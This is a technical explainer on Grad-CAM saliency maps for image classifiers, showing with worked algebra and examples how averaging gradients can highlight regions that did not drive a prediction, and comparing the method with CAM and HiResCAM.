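# Grad-CAM and gradient averaging: why its heatmaps can highlight regions that do not drive the prediction

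## How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, is a method for explaining the output of a neural network that classifies images. Given an image and a class, such as "dog", it produces a heatmap, which is a coarse grid of numbers shown as colours over the image, with high values where the method locates evidence for that class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016), and it remains one of the most common of its kind. Researchers use the heatmaps to argue that a network bases its output on the right part of an image, such as a lesion in an X-ray rather than a label in the corner. That argument holds only if the highlighted region drove the output. In some networks, Grad-CAM can highlight regions that did not, because it averages a gradient over all parts of the image.

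### From image to class score

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the layer's input, multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products, which gives one number (an activation) at each position. The grid of activations from one filter is called a feature map, or channel. One filter may produce high activations on fur, another on vertical edges. Most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and their feature maps get smaller in deeper layers. In VGG-16, a network common in work on Grad-CAM, the last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 activations each.

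A position is one cell of that grid. With the usual input of 224 × 224 pixels, a position in VGG-16's last feature maps corresponds roughly to a patch of 16 × 16 pixels. The match isn't exact because each activation also depends on a much wider area around the patch.

The final stage of the network, its head, turns the feature maps into one number for each class, called the class score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Grad-CAM uses the score before softmax. An advantage of this is that the score for "dog" does not depend on the score for "cat", whereas the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen.

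The two main kinds of head are pooled and dense. A pooled head, as in the ResNet family, begins with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. A single layer of weights then combines these means into class scores. The mean doesn't depend on where in the grid the high activations are, so a pooled head treats all positions alike. A dense head, as in VGG, has a separate weight for every position of every feature map, so fur in the upper left can raise the score for "dog" while the same fur in the lower right leaves it unchanged.

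### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM extends an earlier method that works only with pooled heads. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that such a head already contains the ingredients of a heatmap. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, let $Z$ be the number of positions, and let $w^c_k$ be the weight that connects the mean of feature map $k$ to class $c$. The class score $y^c$ is then

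$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The second form only changes the order of the sums, but it splits the score into one term for each position. The class activation map (CAM) is the grid of those terms:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

Zhou and colleagues sum the activations, while this version averages them, which changes only the scale. They also leave out the last layer's bias term, which they found hardly affects accuracy. They then enlarge the map to the size of the image for display.

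For example, suppose there are two feature maps of 2 × 2 positions. The first has an activation of 4 in the top left and zeros elsewhere, and the second has a 2 in the top right and zeros elsewhere. The weights for the class are 3 and −1. The means of the maps are 1 and 0.5, so the class score is 3 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. The class activation map has 12 in the top left, −2 in the top right and zeros below. Dividing each value by the number of positions, four, gives 3, −0.5, 0 and 0, which add up to 2.5. Each of these four numbers is a contribution, the amount that one position adds to the class score when the head is linear.

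CAM therefore shows exactly how a pooled head computes its score from the last feature maps. But it needs the weights $w^c_k$, one per feature map and class, which a network with a dense head lacks. To use CAM on AlexNet and VGG, Zhou and colleagues replaced the dense layers with a new convolutional layer and a pooled head, then trained the altered networks further on the 1.3 million training images of the 1,000-class ImageNet challenge. The rebuilt networks were less accurate. The share of validation images for which the network's top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though two extra convolutional layers brought AlexNet back to 44.9%. A more serious problem is that the map explains the rebuilt network, not the original.

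### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged and computes its weights from gradients. The gradient of the class score with respect to an activation, written $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, is the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes slightly and all the others in the layer stay fixed. A gradient of 0.5 means raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. A negative gradient means raising the activation lowers the score. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes these gradients for every activation in a layer in one backward pass.

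Grad-CAM starts with an ordinary forward pass of the image through the network, storing the class scores and the feature maps of a chosen layer. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because deep convolutional layers capture whole objects and their parts while keeping the spatial arrangement, which dense layers lose. In their tests on VGG-16 and AlexNet, the heatmaps located the object less well the earlier the layer was.

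The user then picks a class. The backward pass starts with a gradient of 1 for that class's score and 0 for all the others, and it stops at the chosen layer. For VGG-16 this yields 14 × 14 × 512 gradients (about 100,000), one for each activation in that layer.

Next comes the averaging. For each feature map, Grad-CAM takes the mean of the gradients over all positions:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

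$\alpha^c_k$ is the channel weight of feature map $k$ for class $c$. In VGG-16, averaging reduces the 196 gradients for each feature map to one weight, so about 100,000 gradients become 512 weights.

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, followed by a ReLU:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The ReLU sets every negative total to zero. In the small example above, it would turn the −2 in the top right into a 0, so the viewer would no longer see that this position counted against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only the positions that support the class, and they suspected that negative positions mostly belong to other objects in the image. They also used the ReLU because leaving it out raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98% when they drew boxes around objects based on the heatmaps.

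Finally, interpolation enlarges the coarse 14 × 14 grid to the size of the image, which is why the hot regions look like soft blobs. Most software also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, which subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the difference between the largest and the smallest. The hottest spot therefore gets the value 1 whether the evidence for the class was strong or weak, so the same colour in two heatmaps does not mean the same amount of evidence.

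Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It works for any output that has a gradient, not just class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied it to networks that caption images and networks that answer questions about them.

### The reason for averaging

The backward pass gives a separate gradient for each position in a feature map, and Grad-CAM averages these into one number per channel to replace the weights used in CAM. In a pooled head, the classifier weight $w^c_k$ is a single number for how much feature map $k$ counts towards class $c$. Dense heads and captioning networks have no such weight. Selvaraju and colleagues used the mean gradient as a substitute because they could compute it for any of these networks without rebuilding or retraining it. With a pooled head, the mean gradient equals the classifier weight up to a constant factor, which disappears when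 the software rescales the map. They therefore present Grad-CAM as a generalisation of CAM.

The Grad-CAM paper describes the channel weight as a "partial linearization" of the part of the network that follows the chosen layer. The method replaces everything between the feature maps and the class score, however many layers and ReLUs that includes, with one multiplier for each feature map. Each multiplier is the gradient averaged over all positions in the map, so it loses any differences in the gradient between positions.

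The experiments in the paper do not show whether this loss matters. Selvaraju and colleagues tried replacing the mean with the largest gradient in each feature map, and the error rate for boxes rose only from 59.65% to 59.96%. They suggest that a maximum is more sensitive to noise. Taking absolute values of the gradients before averaging gave an error rate of 58.19%. But all these variants still assign one weight to a whole feature map, so the comparison shows which summary of the gradients finds objects best, but not whether keeping each gradient at its own position would work better.

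### What the network used, and where the object is

The error rates above measure how well a heatmap locates an object. To obtain them, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the positions whose heat exceeded 15% of the maximum, drew a box around the largest connected region and compared it with a box drawn by a person. This localisation test makes sense if the aim is to find objects without training on boxes, which was a large part of the original interest in both CAM and Grad-CAM.

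A faithful heatmap shows what the network used, whether or not that is the object. Selvaraju and colleagues drew this distinction and tested faithfulness separately. They covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the ranking of the patches with their ranking in the heatmap. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method that works at the level of pixels. Grad-CAM did better, but its correlation was still far below 1, which would mean full agreement.

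A heatmap can localise an object well without being faithful to the network, and vice versa. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, a faithful heatmap highlights the snow and fails localisation tests, whereas one that closely covers the dog passes them but misleads readers about what the network used.

In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy on test images. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair rather than stethoscopes and white coats, which suggested that the network was using gender as a shortcut. This was likely given the training data, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test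 set. The improvement is consistent with the network having relied on gender, although the skewed data alone would have justified adding those images.

In another example, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and gave the correct breeds of dog and cat less than one in a thousand trillion. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for those breeds still highlighted the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, which is true of localisation. But the heatmaps are less reassuring as an explanation of the network's output, since they looked much as they would have if the network had recognised both animals.

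### Heatmaps as evidence today

Ten years after its introduction, Grad-CAM is still a standard way to support claims about what image models do, particularly in medicine. A 2025 pneumonia study, *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection*, calls it the "de facto standard for medical images" and uses it to check that the model relies on meaningful anatomy. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 studies of dental images in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* and found that Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method. Researchers in 56 of the studies checked, mostly by eye, whether the highlighted region was anatomically plausible, but none tested faithfulness. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) found that Grad-CAM and its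 variants were the most common family of methods across 32 studies of three-dimensional scans. They warn that a match between a heatmap and an anatomical outline does not establish that the model relied on that region.

The method has also spread to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have no convolutional feature maps in the original sense. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to these models. Of these, 135 used the heatmaps only as illustrations, 17 used them for quantitative analysis, and 23 built them into a larger system.

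In *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, Shahid and Mehboob (2026) tested the faithfulness of heatmaps from a detector of faked faces, which are meant for forensic reviewers. They masked the hottest 10% of each image, then the hottest 20%, and so on up to the whole image, and recorded how far the probability of "fake" fell. The detector was right 97.3% of the time, but the average fall was only 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.31 across images. That average includes the last step, which masks the whole image and so gives the same result for any heatmap.

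## What averaging the gradients discards

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, so a change in the gradient at one position changes the channel's weight equally at every position.

### Equal activations get equal heat

The algebra is easier with a single index, so let $p$ stand for a position and leave out the superscript for the class. $A^k_p$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at position $p$, $g^k_p$ is the gradient of the class score $y$ with respect to that activation, and $\alpha_k$ is the mean of $g^k_p$ over all $Z$ positions. Before the final ReLU, Grad-CAM's value at position $p$ is

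$$G_p = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p.$$

Now suppose that positions $p$ and $q$ have the same activation in every feature map. Then

$$G_p - G_q = \sum_k \alpha_k \,(A^k_p - A^k_q) = 0.$$

Two positions $p$ and $q$ with the same activations get equal heat, whatever their gradients are. The score could rise with a feature at $p$ and fall with the same feature at $q$, and the heatmap would show no difference. Shuffling each feature map's gradients among its positions would not change the heatmap either, because the mean gradients would stay the same.

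In a real network with 512 feature maps, two positions rarely have exactly the same activations, but positions with similar activations still get similar values of $G$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two values differ by at most the length of the channel-weight vector times the distance between the two activation vectors. Two patches of similar fur therefore get similar heat. This is correct for a pooled head, but it can be wrong for a dense head, which can weight the same fur differently in different places.

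### Keeping each gradient at its own position

The obvious alternative is to skip the averaging. The element-wise map multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position and then sums over the channels:

$$E_p = \sum_k g^k_p A^k_p.$$

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposed this map as a replacement for Grad-CAM and named it HiResCAM. Earlier that year, *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) had computed the same map at every layer of a network and noted that Grad-CAM differs by first summing the gradients of each feature. When the formula is applied to the colour channels of the input image, it becomes an older method called gradient × input. Draelos and Carin prefer the last convolutional layer because pixel-level maps are too noisy to distinguish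 classes. HiResCAM needs only the forward and backward pass that Grad-CAM already uses.

For a head that consists of a single dense layer, the element-wise map is exact. Such a head computes

$$y = b + \sum_p \sum_k w^k_p A^k_p,$$

where $w^k_p$ is the weight for feature map $k$ at position $p$, and the bias $b$ is a constant. The gradient with respect to $A^k_p$ is just $w^k_p$. Substituting this into the definition gives $E_p = \sum_k w^k_p A^k_p$, and therefore

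$$\sum_p E_p = y - b.$$

So $E_p$ is the contribution of position $p$, and the contributions add up to the class score minus the bias. This is exact because the head adds up these same products $w^k_p A^k_p$. Draelos and Carin compare the head to a regression. In the model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the coefficients $w_1$ and $w_2$ describe the model in general, while the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ explain its output in a particular case. In a network, the convolutional layers supply the $x$ values and the dense layer is the regression.

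The bias is not tied to any position and is the same for every image, so leaving it out loses nothing specific to the image. It also does not affect the gradients. Draelos and Carin point out that Zhou and colleagues therefore did not need to set it to zero to obtain their class activation maps.

### The gap between the two maps

Subtracting one definition from the other gives the difference at each position:

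$$E_p - G_p = \sum_k (g^k_p - \alpha_k)\, A^k_p.$$

Grad-CAM gives a position too little heat when the features active there have gradients above their mean, and too much when the gradients are below it. Summing over all positions gives

$$\sum_p (E_p - G_p) = \sum_k \Big(\sum_p g^k_p A^k_p - \alpha_k \sum_p A^k_p\Big) = Z \sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(g^k, A^k).$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}(g^k, A^k)$ is the covariance of gradient and activation over the positions of feature map $k$, or the mean of their products minus the product of their means. It is positive when the feature is mostly active where it raises the score more than average.

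With a single dense layer, the left-hand side is $y - b$ minus the total of the Grad-CAM map, so the score splits into two parts:

$$y - b = Z\sum_k \alpha_k \bar{A}^k + Z \sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(g^k, A^k),$$

where $\bar{A}^k$ is the mean activation of feature map $k$. The first part, which is also the total of the Grad-CAM map before its ReLU, depends on how much of each feature the image contains. The second depends on where the features are, and Grad-CAM drops it. A total gap of zero does not mean that the maps agree, though, since too much heat at one position can cancel too little at another. They agree at every position if the gradient is constant within each channel, as it is with a pooled head.

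### An example with four positions

For example, a feature map might have four positions with activations of 4, 4, 1 and 0, followed by a dense layer with weights of 2, 0, 0 and 0 and no bias. The class score is 2 × 4 = 8, all of it from position 1. The mean gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM produces heatmap values of 2, 2, 0.5 and 0. Positions 1 and 2 each get 2 out of a total of 4.5, or 44%, even though the dense layer multiplies position 2's activation by zero.

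The differences between the two maps are 6, −2, −0.5 and 0, which add up to 3.5. The formula for the gap gives the same result. The mean of the products of gradient and activation is 2, and the product of the means is 0.5 × 2.25 = 1.125. The covariance is therefore 0.875, and four times that is 3.5.

The table below keeps the activations at 4, 4, 1 and 0 and changes one weight at a time.

| Weights | Class score | Element-wise map | Mean gradient | Grad-CAM before ReLU | Grad-CAM after ReLU |
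|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2, 2, 0.5, 0 | 2, 2, 0.5, 0 |
| 2, −1, 0, 0 | 4 | 8, −4, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 1, 0.25, 0 | 1, 1, 0.25, 0 |
| 2, −3, 0, 0 | −4 | 8, −12, 0, 0 | −0.25 | −1, −1, −0.25, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 0, 0, −10 | 8 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | −2 | −8, −8, −2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If the second weight is −1, position 2 counts against the class but still gets as much heat as position 1. After the usual rescaling to the range 0 to 1, the heatmap is identical to the one for the original weights.

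If the second weight is −3, the mean gradient is negative and the ReLU sets the whole map to zero, even though position 1 still contributes +8. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep the positions that support the class, so the map should show position 1 even though the total score is now −4 and the evidence as a whole is against the class. The element-wise map followed by a ReLU would be 8, 0, 0, 0.

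In the last row, the activation at position 4 is zero, so its weight has no effect on the score for this image. The score is still 8, and all the contributions are the same as in the first row. Yet a weight of −10 there blanks the heatmap, because Grad-CAM's average includes gradients from positions where the feature is absent. Feature maps that have passed through a ReLU often contain many such zeros.

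The single-channel example makes the problem look worse than it usually is, because some of these errors can cancel across hundreds of channels. It shows that averaging can cause such errors, but only tests on trained networks can establish how often this happens.

### The argument against averaging

Draelos and Carin's case against Grad-CAM starts with the individual terms $\alpha_k A^k$ that make up the heatmap. Each term multiplies a feature map $A^k$ by a single number $\alpha_k$, which preserves the relative magnitudes of the map's values and either keeps all their signs or, if the number is negative, flips them all. The weighting therefore cannot increase the value at one position relative to the others or change its sign alone.

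This algebra concerns one feature map at a time, but the heatmap is a weighted sum of several hundred and need not look like any of them. If one feature is active at the dog's head and another at its tail, Grad-CAM can give the head more heat than the tail because the two features have different channel weights. However, it must give the same heat to positions with the same activations, as proved above.

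The argument also requires the network to treat positions differently, since otherwise there are no local changes of scale and sign to lose. A network with a dense head can do this, but how large the differences are in a trained network has to be measured, and the results vary. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) converted malware files into images, trained networks on them and computed both maps. It found the differences negligible and used only Grad-CAM for its measurements, though it expected larger differences at intermediate layers. Its illustrated comparison covers only two files. Draelos and Carin, who tested photographs on networks with a dense layer, found that the maps often differed visibly.

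Draelos and Carin's remaining premise is that a heatmap meant as an explanation should be faithful, whether or not it covers the object. A head with a single dense layer adds up the contributions to get the score, so they take those contributions as the correct answer. A map that replaces each weight with an average over the whole feature map shows the result of a different calculation.

Grad-CAM can therefore highlight positions that did not add to the score, and nothing in the method prevents this, though this does not show that most Grad-CAM heatmaps are misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an overview of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs, lists the problem as a "known failure" of Grad-CAM and attributes it to the "ReLU-and-average step", but the averaging alone is enough to cause it. In the first row of the table, position 2 is highlighted before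 the ReLU is applied, even though it did not add to the score, and the ReLU changes nothing.

There is also an argument for averaging. *CAMERAS* (2021), which introduces another heatmap method, warns against replacing the channel weight with a separate gradient for each position, because a small change in the activations can cause an exaggerated change in those gradients. Averaging dampens that change. This does not matter for a single dense layer, where the gradients are fixed weights that do not depend on the activations. It does matter for heads with several layers, whose gradients can jump when a ReLU switches on or off. Even there, averaging only partly helps. A unit in the first dense layer is connected to every position, so when it switches, it can change the gradients across the whole grid and shift the mean as well. The mean also describes the feature map as a whole, so even if it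 is steadier, it is of limited use to someone who wants to know about one position.

### What it means to use a position

With a single dense layer, there is good reason to treat the contributions as what the network used. Setting all the activations at position $p$ to zero and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the score by exactly $E_p$, regardless of the order in which positions are removed. If a position's contribution is zero, the score would be the same without the features there.

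But this depends on comparing each activation with zero. Zero is a natural choice after a ReLU, since it usually means that the filter detected nothing. However, if the feature in the example has an activation of about 3 at position 1 in nearly every image, this image differs from most others there only by the extra 1, which adds 2 to the score rather than 8. Some other methods use a reference value like this 3, but their results then depend on the value chosen.

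A contribution can also fail to reflect the importance of an absent feature. In the last row of the table, position 4 contributes nothing because its activation is zero, yet the score is more sensitive to that position than to any other. If the feature appeared there with an activation of 1, the score would fall from 8 to −2. A network that recognises a class partly by the absence of a feature is, in an ordinary sense, using the place where the feature is missing, but the element-wise map leaves that place dark.

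Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, distinguish two meanings of importance. An input can be important because changing it would greatly change the output (sensitivity), or because it makes up a large part of the output's value (contribution). They prove that no heatmap can fully capture both in general, even for functions made of linear pieces. For sensitivity, they require the map to depend only on the weights and bias of the linear piece containing the input, not on where the input lies within that piece. For contribution, they require that the output be recoverable from the map and the input. A linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a bias, and a map with $D$ values cannot hold all $D + 1$ numbers.

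The element-wise map measures how much each position contributes to a class score, not how sensitive the score is to that position, so it is exact only when "used" means "contributed". It also sums the channels at each position. If one feature contributes +100 and another −100, the position looks unused even though the head used both features heavily. Each map also covers only one class score. A patch of fur that adds 8 to both the "dog" and "cat" scores is highlighted in both maps but has no effect on which class scores higher.

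Each activation depends on more than its own patch of the image, so a network can use pixels under a dark position in the heatmap through a bright position next to it. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) observed this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They hid the lower part of the image from a network, and the element-wise map was blank over a considerably larger area than the hidden part.

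These are good reasons not to read too much into an element-wise map, but they don't justify preferring Grad-CAM, because its value at a position measures neither that position's contribution to the score nor the score's sensitivity to it.

### Heads with several layers

The exactness proof covers a head with one dense layer, but VGG-16 has three, with ReLUs between them. Draelos and Carin state that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for such networks. They recommend CAM with a pooled head or HiResCAM with a single dense layer when people need to trust the explanation.

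Part of the result still holds for a head made of dense layers and ReLUs, because such a head is piecewise linear. For a given image, some of its units are active and the others output zero. As long as that pattern does not change, the head behaves like a single dense layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the gradient at each position as a sum over all paths from that position's activation to the class score through active units, where each path adds the product of the weights along it. Grad-CAM averages these sums over the feature map to get the channel's weight.

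The element-wise map then still has a known total. Srinivas and Fleuret show that in a ReLU network without biases, the output equals the sum of all inputs multiplied by their gradients. The proof rests on the fact that scaling the input by a positive factor $t$ scales the output by the same factor. Applied to the head, with the feature maps as its input, this gives

$$y(tA) = t\,y(A).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

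$$\sum_p \sum_k g^k_p A^k_p = y.$$

Each unit's bias adds a term equal to the bias times the gradient of the score with respect to that bias. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checks the version with biases numerically and reports an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, no more than rounding. This works only if the network is in evaluation mode. Otherwise dropout, which switches off units at random during training, changes which units are active on each pass.

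In a single dense layer, the bias is the same for every image, but in a deeper head the bias terms depend on which units are active. They therefore vary between images, and the element-wise map omits them. How much this matters depends on the network. Grabska-Barwińska found that setting all the biases in VGG-16 to zero had little effect on its maps. In ResNet-50, she computed maps at successive layers for a photograph of a gazelle, and many of them had negative totals although the class score was 18.3. After she removed the biases and trained the network further, the total at every layer equalled the new score of 20.2, and the maps matched the gazelle's position better. But these changes hardly improved her best ResNet-50 heatmaps in tests that removed parts of the image, and she concluded that an explanation can be useful without accounting for the whole score.

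A correct total does not guarantee that each position's share is correct. Suppose a head has two positions with activations of 4 each and computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_1 + A_2 - 5)$. The score is 3 and both gradients are 1, so the element-wise map assigns 4 to each position, and the bias contributes the remaining −5. But removing either position lowers the score to 0, a fall of 3 rather than 4. The two falls add up to 6, twice the score. When positions interact like this, there is no single correct way to divide the score among them.

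The element-wise map can also miss a position that affects the score. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A)$, which stops rising once $A$ reaches 1. At an activation of 2, the score is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the map is zero at that position, even though setting the activation to zero would lower the score to 0.

With a deep head, a nonzero value in the element-wise map still guarantees that the score responds to small changes at that position, because at least one gradient there must be nonzero. A zero value doesn't guarantee that the score is unaffected by the position. If the head has no connection to a position, all the gradients there are zero, so the map is zero too. Grad-CAM, by contrast, can highlight a position with no connection to the score if a feature is active there and that feature's gradients elsewhere don't average out to zero.

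The same limits apply to any network if the user picks an earlier layer, because all later layers, including convolutions and ReLUs, then act as the head. *There and Back Again* (2020), an analysis of heatmap methods based on backpropagation, concludes that Grad-CAM fails at every layer except the last convolutional one. At those earlier layers, the element-wise map can still keep each gradient at its original position, but its values are no longer exact contributions.

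## Networks for which averaging changes nothing

Many widely used networks have a pooled head, which makes the gradient of the class score the same at every position of a last-layer feature map. Grad-CAM therefore averages equal numbers, so the averaging loses no information.

### Why the gradients are equal

With the bias included, the class score from a pooled head is

$$y = b + \sum_k w_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p A^k_p.$$

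Each activation appears once in this sum, multiplied by $w_k/Z$. Its gradient is therefore

$$g^k_p = \frac{w_k}{Z},$$

which doesn't depend on $p$. The mean of $Z$ copies of $w_k/Z$ is again $w_k/Z$, so $\alpha_k = g^k_p$ at every position and

$$G_p = E_p = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_p = \frac{M_p}{Z},$$

where $M_p$ is the class activation map. CAM, Grad-CAM and the element-wise map therefore agree up to the factor $Z$. The comparison requires the same treatment of negative values, so a ReLU has to follow all three maps or none. The values of $E_p$ add up to $y - b$, and the covariance term that Grad-CAM normally drops is zero because the gradient is constant. Selvaraju and colleagues proved the equality of CAM and Grad-CAM, and Draelos and Carin added the element-wise map. They also describe it from the side of the backward pass, which splits $w_k$ evenly among the positions that the pooling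 averaged.

The earlier example had one feature map with activations of 4, 4, 1 and 0. A pooled head with a weight of 2 turns their mean of 2.25 into a score of 4.5. The gradient is 0.5 at every position, and the positions contribute 2, 2, 0.5 and 0 to the score. Grad-CAM gave these same four values for the dense head with weights of 2, 0, 0 and 0, whose whole score came from position 1. The heatmap is therefore right for the pooled head but wrong for the dense head, and a viewer can't tell from the heatmap alone whether it is right.

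In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) built a network in which averaging the gradient changes nothing. Its head has no learned weights and scores each class by averaging a fixed group of feature maps. The gradient of a class's score is therefore one constant across that class's feature maps and zero for all the others, so the plain average of those maps is the Grad-CAM heatmap, up to scale. One forward pass yields a heatmap for every class. For a photograph of a stork, the correlation between the averaged feature maps and Grad-CAM was 1.0 at the deepest layer.

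### Which networks qualify

Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as families with a pooled head. But researchers often change the head, so a network from one of these families may not have a pooled one. For their own experiments, Draelos and Carin removed the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and ended each in a dense layer, because otherwise the maps they wanted to compare would have been identical.

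The equality depends on three conditions:

- The heatmap must explain the feature maps that the pooling averages. At an earlier layer, the convolutions and ReLUs in between can give each position a different gradient, and later tests show how much this matters. A single ReLU is enough, because it blocks the gradient wherever its output is zero.
- The head must weight all positions equally. A dense head doesn't. Nor does the standard vision transformer, which collects information from the image patches in an extra "class token" and classifies from that. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, found that this breaks the equality.
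- The output must depend on the feature maps only through their means. The label of a single pixel or the score of a single detected box depends on location, so segmentation and detection networks need separate treatment.

### Further layers after the pooling

Some networks pass the pooled features through more layers before they reach a class score. Let $m_k$ be the mean of feature map $k$ and let $f$ stand for everything after the pooling, so that $y = f(m_1, \dots, m_K)$. The chain rule gives

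$$g^k_p = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_k},$$

which is again the same at every position. Grad-CAM and the element-wise map still agree, however many layers $f$ contains. CAM no longer applies, because no single weight connects a feature map to a class.

However, the values no longer have to add up to the score. Their total is

$$\sum_p E_p = \sum_k m_k \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_k},$$

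which generally differs from $f$. For example, suppose the head computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2m - 2)$ from the feature map above. The score is 2.5 and the gradient is still 0.5 everywhere, so both maps are 2, 2, 0.5 and 0, with a total of 4.5. Setting the first two activations to zero would lower the score by 2.5, although the map assigns them 4 together.

The network in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* is of this kind. It consists of MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, followed by global average pooling, a layer of 256 ReLU units and the output layer. The study computed its heatmaps at the last convolutional output, so Grad-CAM and the element-wise map had to agree. Any differences must have come from rounding or from the way the software produced the images. The study found these differences negligible, but this is not evidence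 that averaging is harmless with a dense head.

Bin Zaqy and Bent report that the two maps also stay equal when the linear layer is followed by a tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. They use this output in networks that estimate the time of day from photographs of plants. For any one output, the tanh multiplies all the gradients by the same factor, so even the rescaled heatmap stays the same. The two maps also agree if the backward pass starts from the softmax probability instead of the class score, because softmax is also a function of the pooled features, but they then show the evidence for a class relative to the other classes.

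### Two dogs in one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows two similar dogs, one on the left and one on the right, and the heatmap for "dog" highlights both. The network's classification head determines whether the heatmap should highlight both.

Suppose one feature has an activation of 4 at each of the two dogs and zero at the two remaining positions. A pooled head with a weight of 2 gives a score of 4, and each dog contributes 2. Setting either dog's activation to zero leaves a score of 2. The network used both dogs, so heat on both is correct.

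The contributions measure what went into the score, so they include both dogs, even though one may have been enough for the network to choose "dog". If the score for "cat" is 1, for example, "dog" still wins with either dog removed.

If a dense head has a weight of 2 at the left dog and zero elsewhere, the whole score comes from the left dog. Grad-CAM still gives both dogs equal heat, as in the earlier example, but here the heat on the right dog is an error. Training photographs usually show dogs in many places, so a trained dense head is unlikely to give one side zero weight. It can still weight the sides unequally, and the Grad-CAM heatmap would not show the difference.

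Averaging clearly changes the heatmap when the head uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature map. If an image shows two dogs and the activations are 5 for the left dog and 4 for the right, only the left one affects the score. The gradient is zero at the right dog, so the element-wise map leaves it dark. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole map, so it highlights both dogs.

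### What can still mislead

With a linear pooled head, the heatmap correctly shows how much each position in the last feature maps contributed to the prediction, but not necessarily how much the pixels underneath contributed.

Each activation depends on an area of the image called its receptive field. A 3 × 3 filter covers three positions across, and a second one on top of it covers five. Whenever the network halves the size of its grid, each further step reaches twice as many pixels. In a standard ResNet18, the receptive field at the last convolutional layer is 435 pixels wide, almost twice the width of the usual input. This is an outer limit, and pixels near the centre usually count for more. Still, the activation at the left dog may depend partly on the right dog, or on the grass between them. Earlier layers have smaller receptive fields, as Selvaraju and colleagues note, but the equality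 no longer holds there.

Enlarging the heatmap to the size of the image is a separate source of error. ResNet18 reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid, so each value in the heatmap covers 1,024 pixels. Interpolation then adds smooth transitions that the network never computed. Draelos and Carin consider enlargement acceptable because convolutional networks preserve the spatial arrangement of the image. That argument is reasonable for rough locations but not for fine detail. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to help train a segmentation network, it missed some thin bicycles, and they suspected that even a 14 × 14 grid was too coarse.

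These errors may help explain why Farvardin and Chapman's heatmaps did worse in pixel-removal tests than methods that find important regions by masking parts of the input, even though the heatmaps exactly match the computation of the network's head.

### Blank and misplaced heatmaps on silicon wafers

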